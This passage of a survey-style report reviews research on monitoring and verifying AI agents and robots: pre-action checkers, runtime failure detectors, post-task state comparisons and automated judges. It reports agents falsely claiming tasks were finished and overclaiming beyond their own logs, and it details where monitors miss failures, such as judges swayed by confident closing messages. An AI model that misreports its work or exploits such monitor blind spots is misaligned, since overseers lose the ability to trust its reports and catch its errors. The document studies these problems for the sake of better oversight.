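A separate test supports this. On actions that people had labelled as good or flawed, HiViG rejected only 1.9% of the good ones, but its other published scores imply that it caught only about 18% of the flawed ones. The test data differed from HiViG's training data, so HiViG might do better on familiar programs.

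The summary can also be wrong. In one run, an agent that was supposed to delete an alarm on a phone only closed the panel with the alarm's details, but HiViG recorded the alarm as deleted. An error like this can do more harm than a single bad approval, because the agent relies on the summary for the rest of the task. HiViG also roughly doubles the time per step with Qwen3-VL-32B, from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

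### Comparing a robot's plan with its movements

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, present a method called SEAL that looks for mismatches between a robot's written plan and its movement before the robot moves, unlike monitors that watch a movement in progress. It uses a version of the robot model π0 that the team trained to write plans:

1. The model writes the plan and the next subtask, such as "pick up the soup".
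2. It generates ten different movement sequences for that subtask.
3. A simulator plays each of them out.
4. GPT-4o compares images of each final state with the written subtask.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The team tested SEAL on simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with 50 attempts at each. The table compares it with π0 without a written plan, with an earlier method that picks short movements using a learned score, and with the planning model alone. All the models were trained on the largest of three datasets.

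| Condition | No written plan (%) | Learned score (%) | Written plan (%) | Written plan and SEAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 71 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 81 | 91 |
| Extra or different objects nearby | 84 | 83 | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | 28 | 23 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar subtasks | 16 | 16 | 38 | 53 |

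SEAL did better than the written plan alone in every condition. The gain was largest with a new camera angle, where the planning model's ten movements were often wrong but included some that were good enough.

SEAL can't help if none of the ten sequences is good. If each has a 20% chance of success and the chances are independent, at least one of the ten will work 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If each has a 1% chance, at least one will work 10% of the time. This may be why SEAL didn't help with new combinations when the model had trained on the smallest dataset. It succeeded at 16% of them, compared with 18% for the written plan alone.

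All of these results come from simulation, and SEAL predicts the outcome of a movement with the same simulator that runs the test, so its predictions are essentially perfect. In effect, the robot tries each subtask ten times and keeps an attempt that seems to have worked. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either would sometimes be wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when one object hides another or when it has to judge whether the gripper is holding an object.

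SEAL doesn't check the plan, because GPT-4o compares the movement with the written subtask, not the user's instruction. This hardly mattered on familiar tasks, since the plans were almost always right. But if the user asks for the soup and the model writes "pick up the butter", SEAL will reject a movement that would pick up the soup and choose one that would pick up the butter.

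## Checking during and after execution

A monitor that watches an action has more information than a checker that approves it in advance, which has to predict what the action will do. With robots, the monitor may still be able to prevent damage, because a movement takes several seconds and the robot can stop partway.

### Sentinel's two detectors

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, presented Sentinel, which runs two detectors side by side.

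One of them, STAC, relies on the fact that many robot models predict further ahead than they move. Suppose a model predicts ten movements, carries out five and then predicts another ten. It has now predicted movements six to ten twice, and the two predictions should roughly agree. STAC measures the difference D each time this happens and adds up the differences over the run:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

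STAC raises an alarm when η passes a level that only about 5% of successful practice runs reached. A robot's random choice between two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, isn't a sign of trouble, so STAC samples many predictions each time and compares the whole sets.

Suppose someone asks for the soup and the robot reaches smoothly for the butter. Each prediction is consistent with the last, so every D is small and η stays low. STAC never receives the instruction, so it can detect a robot that keeps changing course but not one that moves steadily toward the wrong object.

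The other detector uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. This could reveal the mistake with the butter. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, so the detector suits failures that develop gradually. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video, it labelled every run a failure, including the successful ones.

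| Failures caught (%) | STAC | Vision-language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic movement, simulated | 99 | 77 | 100 |
| Consistent but wrong movement, simulated | 44 | – | 93 |
| Real robot pushing a chair | 80 | 90 | 100 |

On the erratic failures, using both detectors raised the false-alarm rate from 6% with STAC alone to 13%. The chair test had only ten failed runs and ten successful ones.

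These results are two years old, and each robot model had learned only one task, so it could not confuse one instruction with another. Agia and colleagues caused the failures by changing the size or position of objects. STAC also seems to work poorly on newer models. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried it on π0.5 in *Progress Probes P²* and found that it separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance, possibly because π0.5 often fails by smoothly repeating a familiar movement.

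### Three monitors from 2026

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor reads π0.5's internal activations. They trained a simple linear function, or *probe*, to estimate from the activations what share of the task remains, using only successful demonstrations. If successful runs last μ seconds on average, the monitor computes

lag = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

at time t and raises an alarm when the lag gets too large. For example, if successful runs take 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the lag is 0.3. The calculation takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond because the model has already produced the activations.

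ReAP, which Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, describe, tries to give an earlier warning. One part estimates from the camera images whether the robot is failing now. The other takes the movements the robot proposes, predicts how the scene will look to the first part afterwards, and estimates the risk of failure there. An alarm from either part counts. The prediction does depend on the proposed movements, since replacing them with movements from another run of the same task lowered that part's balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.665. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone.)

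*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses only the cameras and the instruction, so it can monitor a robot without access to the model that controls it. It estimates which phase the task is in (such as picking or placing), whether something has failed, and whether the task is complete.

| Monitor | Simulation | Real robots | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | AUROC 0.91 for whole runs, 0.79 for single moments | AUROC 0.78 for single moments | 60% of the way through the run |
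| ReAP | Balanced accuracy 0.80 | Balanced accuracy 0.80 | 41% of the way through in simulation, counting a missed failure as 100% |
| RoboMonitor | Caught 11 of 12 failures | Caught 15 of 18 failures | Not reported |

AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. The three monitors were tested on different tasks with different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

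Some of the averages look better than the detailed results. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of successful runs, Progress Probes had caught none of the simulated failures a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. It averaged 0.72 on the six real-robot tasks, compared with 0.78 overall, and scored 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, far worse than guessing. A few spilled beans hardly change the image, so they may hardly change the activations either. RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time after training on 52 labelled runs, but it was much weaker at recognizing failures until it had trained on 100.

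None of the three studies tested failures of meaning separately from failures of motion. Their designs suggest that a probe that reads the robot's own activations could miss a misunderstood instruction, because a robot that has mistaken the butter for its target may register normal progress towards it. But π0.5's attention sometimes follows the right object while its arm goes elsewhere, so a probe trained to look for that conflict might detect it.

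ReAP has less chance of noticing a wrong object, because neither of its parts receives the instruction. If the same scene could call for either the soup or the butter, ReAP would probably count a smooth delivery of the butter as a success even if the instruction asked for the soup. Two of its four simulated tests used LIBERO's Long tasks, where the scene usually reveals the task, so they were unlikely to expose this weakness. RoboMonitor receives the instruction and probably has the best chance of the three of noticing a wrong object, but Ajith and colleagues report no test in which the robot competently carried out a task other than the one requested.

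### Whether to act on an alarm

An accurate alarm is useful only if the robot can do something better than carry on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the state of a simulated robot throughout each run, then returning to the saved states to try different responses. These included continuing and a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, may lower and open its gripper, backs away and tries again.

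For one model, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. With the scripted recovery, 33 did. In runs with such a point, the last one typically came at step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the recovery, out of a maximum of 220. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm stops moving caught 88% of failures, but at step 133 on average, which was often too late to save the attempt.

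The robot could still stop, reset and start again, which at least avoids wasting the rest of a doomed attempt. Whether this pays depends on the false alarms. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of those that the monitor catches, s the saving from each failure caught, and w the waste from each false alarm. Stopping breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

f = p·d·s / ((1 − p)·w)

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that one reset is equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Stopping a failed run at step 133 saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to restart a task it was about to complete, so one false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 caught failures. Since only 13.7% of runs failed, the monitor would produce a net saving only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 1.0% of successful runs. It raised them on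 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognized every failure at the first step, the limit would be about 3%.

In 15 comparisons covering five monitors, none was clearly better than never intervening, although the usual measures of accuracy and timing had favoured the same monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts. Alarms did much less harm when they triggered a scripted recovery instead of a reset, but they were still not clearly worthwhile for models that usually succeed. When the researchers weakened a model until it failed about a third of the time, one monitor was slightly better than never intervening.

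These results depend on how little harm the failures did. In every failed run, a simulated robot ran out of time, so stopping it early saved only time. If a robot is about to crush something, stopping early matters far more and may justify a few needless resets. The study didn't include the three newer monitors, but if resets were as burdensome as it assumes, the 5% false-alarm rate behind the Progress Probes figures would be too high.

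RoboMonitor's trials offer some evidence that a robot can recover from a failure after an alarm. The system ran on a real robot that packs reels into a tote. It caught 15 failures with no false alarms, attempted a recovery after each, and succeeded 13 times. It completed 35 of 40 trials, but we can't tell how many of the 35 would have succeeded without the monitor because no comparison was run.

### Comparing the state before and after

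Once a task is finished, a checker can examine what actually changed. For the dissolve task, it might do three things:

- Test a postcondition, that slide 1 now has the transition "dissolve".
- Compare the presentation with a copy made beforehand, to confirm that the other slides are the same.
- Reopen the saved file and read the setting back, in case the program displayed the change without saving it.

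The comparison would catch an agent that applied the dissolve to every slide. If C is the set of changes the agent made, R the changes the task requires and F the changes it forbids, the result passes when

R ⊆ C and C ∩ F = ∅

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) scores browser agents on whether they make every required change and leave alone what should stay the same. In one task, the agent must mark all five unread invoice emails as read. It fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message.

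Somebody still has to decide what belongs in F. Programs change things on their own, such as the date a file was last opened, and a check that forbids every unlisted change will reject good results. A check on the agent's method can also be too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required certain steps in order caught all 50 planted cases of an agent using the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that had passed the benchmark's own check.

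### Agents that report success wrongly

It would be cheaper to ask the agent whether it succeeded, but its answer is often wrong.

Yin and colleagues gave agents 519 browser tasks twice, once on a normal website and once on a version with a fault that a competent person could work around. They scored each run by the data stored on the server, not by what the agent or the page reported. On the faulty sites, six agents that read the page as text had failed in 54% to 85% of the runs they declared finished, depending on the model. Three agents that worked only from screenshots declared fewer runs finished, but 65% to 94% of those had failed.

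The text-based agents did especially badly with fake confirmations, failing 70% of the time when the site reported success but the server stored nothing. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for a shopping order, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. It stopped voluntarily after five steps, so more time wouldn't have helped. On the normal site, it completed the same task. Yin and colleagues recommend reading the stored state again before finishing, which here would mean reloading the order page rather than rereading the confirmation.

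The faults were deliberate, so these rates are higher than an ordinary user should expect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined runs without planted faults. The results of the two studies have different denominators:

| Setting | What the figure counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Websites with deliberate faults, text-based agents | Runs declared finished that had failed | 54–85 |
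| Airline and retail customer service | Failed runs reported as successes | 45–48 |
| Telecom customer service | Failed runs reported as successes | 3 |
| Personal apps, coding agents | Failed runs with a recorded verdict that were marked as successes | 75.8 |

Most of the customer-service runs succeeded, so false reports made up only about 6% of all runs. The figure for personal apps comes from GPT-4o and other old models. Advani suggests that false reports were so rare in the telecom tests because the simulated customer could independently check the state of the account or device. That is plausible, but telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this, and its tasks differed in other ways.

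Some false reports are easy to detect because they contradict the agent's own records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) limits the term "overclaim" to such statements, for example when an agent says it ran a test but its log contains no such run. The log doesn't help with a fake confirmation, because it also records a success.

An agent can also complete a task without reporting that it has done so. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a test of simulated robots, the model InternVL3.5-38B met its goal in 399 runs but failed to report it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around. An agent that doesn't detect that it has finished may go on to undo its own work.

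### Automated judges

A common alternative is to have another language model judge from the record whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with five kinds of prompt on the customer-service runs, and in one condition gave them the full task specification. No combination scored above an AUROC of 0.65 in separating false successes from real ones. The judges gave too much weight to the agent's closing message. Confident phrases such as "your refund has been processed" raised their ratings of task completion by 0.27 to 0.36, regardless of what had happened.

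A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It had learned which wording tends to accompany a false report, so it could help decide which runs a person should examine. But it doesn't check the refund either, and it might miss false reports that are worded differently. The judges ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may accept fewer false reports.

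Judges that look at screenshots may not find the evidence they need on the screen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accepted a screen because it resembled the right one, or overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". They also rejected successful runs when the change wasn't visible, for example after the agent deleted an item from a database.

Code that inspects the application directly judges finished tasks more accurately than a language model does. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 finished computer tasks, and a coded check agreed with them on 113, compared with 95 for a language model. Both used the same checklist, so the gap comes from how they gathered the evidence. However, someone has to write such code for each application, while a language model can at least try to judge a task that nobody prepared for.

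An imperfect judge can still be useful if it sends the agent back to work. *Are We Done Yet?* (2025) reports that a judge that was at most 73% accurate on Mac tasks raised agents' success rates by a relative 27% on average. An increase of that size would take an agent from 40% to about 51%.

### Too late, or against the wrong specification

Checking the finished result shows its real effects, including ones nobody predicted, but only after they have happened. If an agent emails the wrong person, reading the "Sent" folder will only confirm the mistake. Checking after every step reduces the delay, and an agent that works on a copy can run the whole check before anything permanent happens. Neither helps much when the last step is irreversible.

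Checking later doesn't fill gaps in the specification. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give database tables the same indexes whether they were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests compared the actual indexes and passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But neither test included a table whose key already combined several columns, and for those tables the code returned before making sure that the indexes existed.

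The same can happen without a programming error. Suppose the agent adds the dissolve to slide 1, leaves every other slide alone and saves the presentation over the old version, which a colleague still needed. The colleague has lost that version, but all three checks pass because the postcondition holds, the comparison shows no forbidden change, and the saved file contains the right setting.
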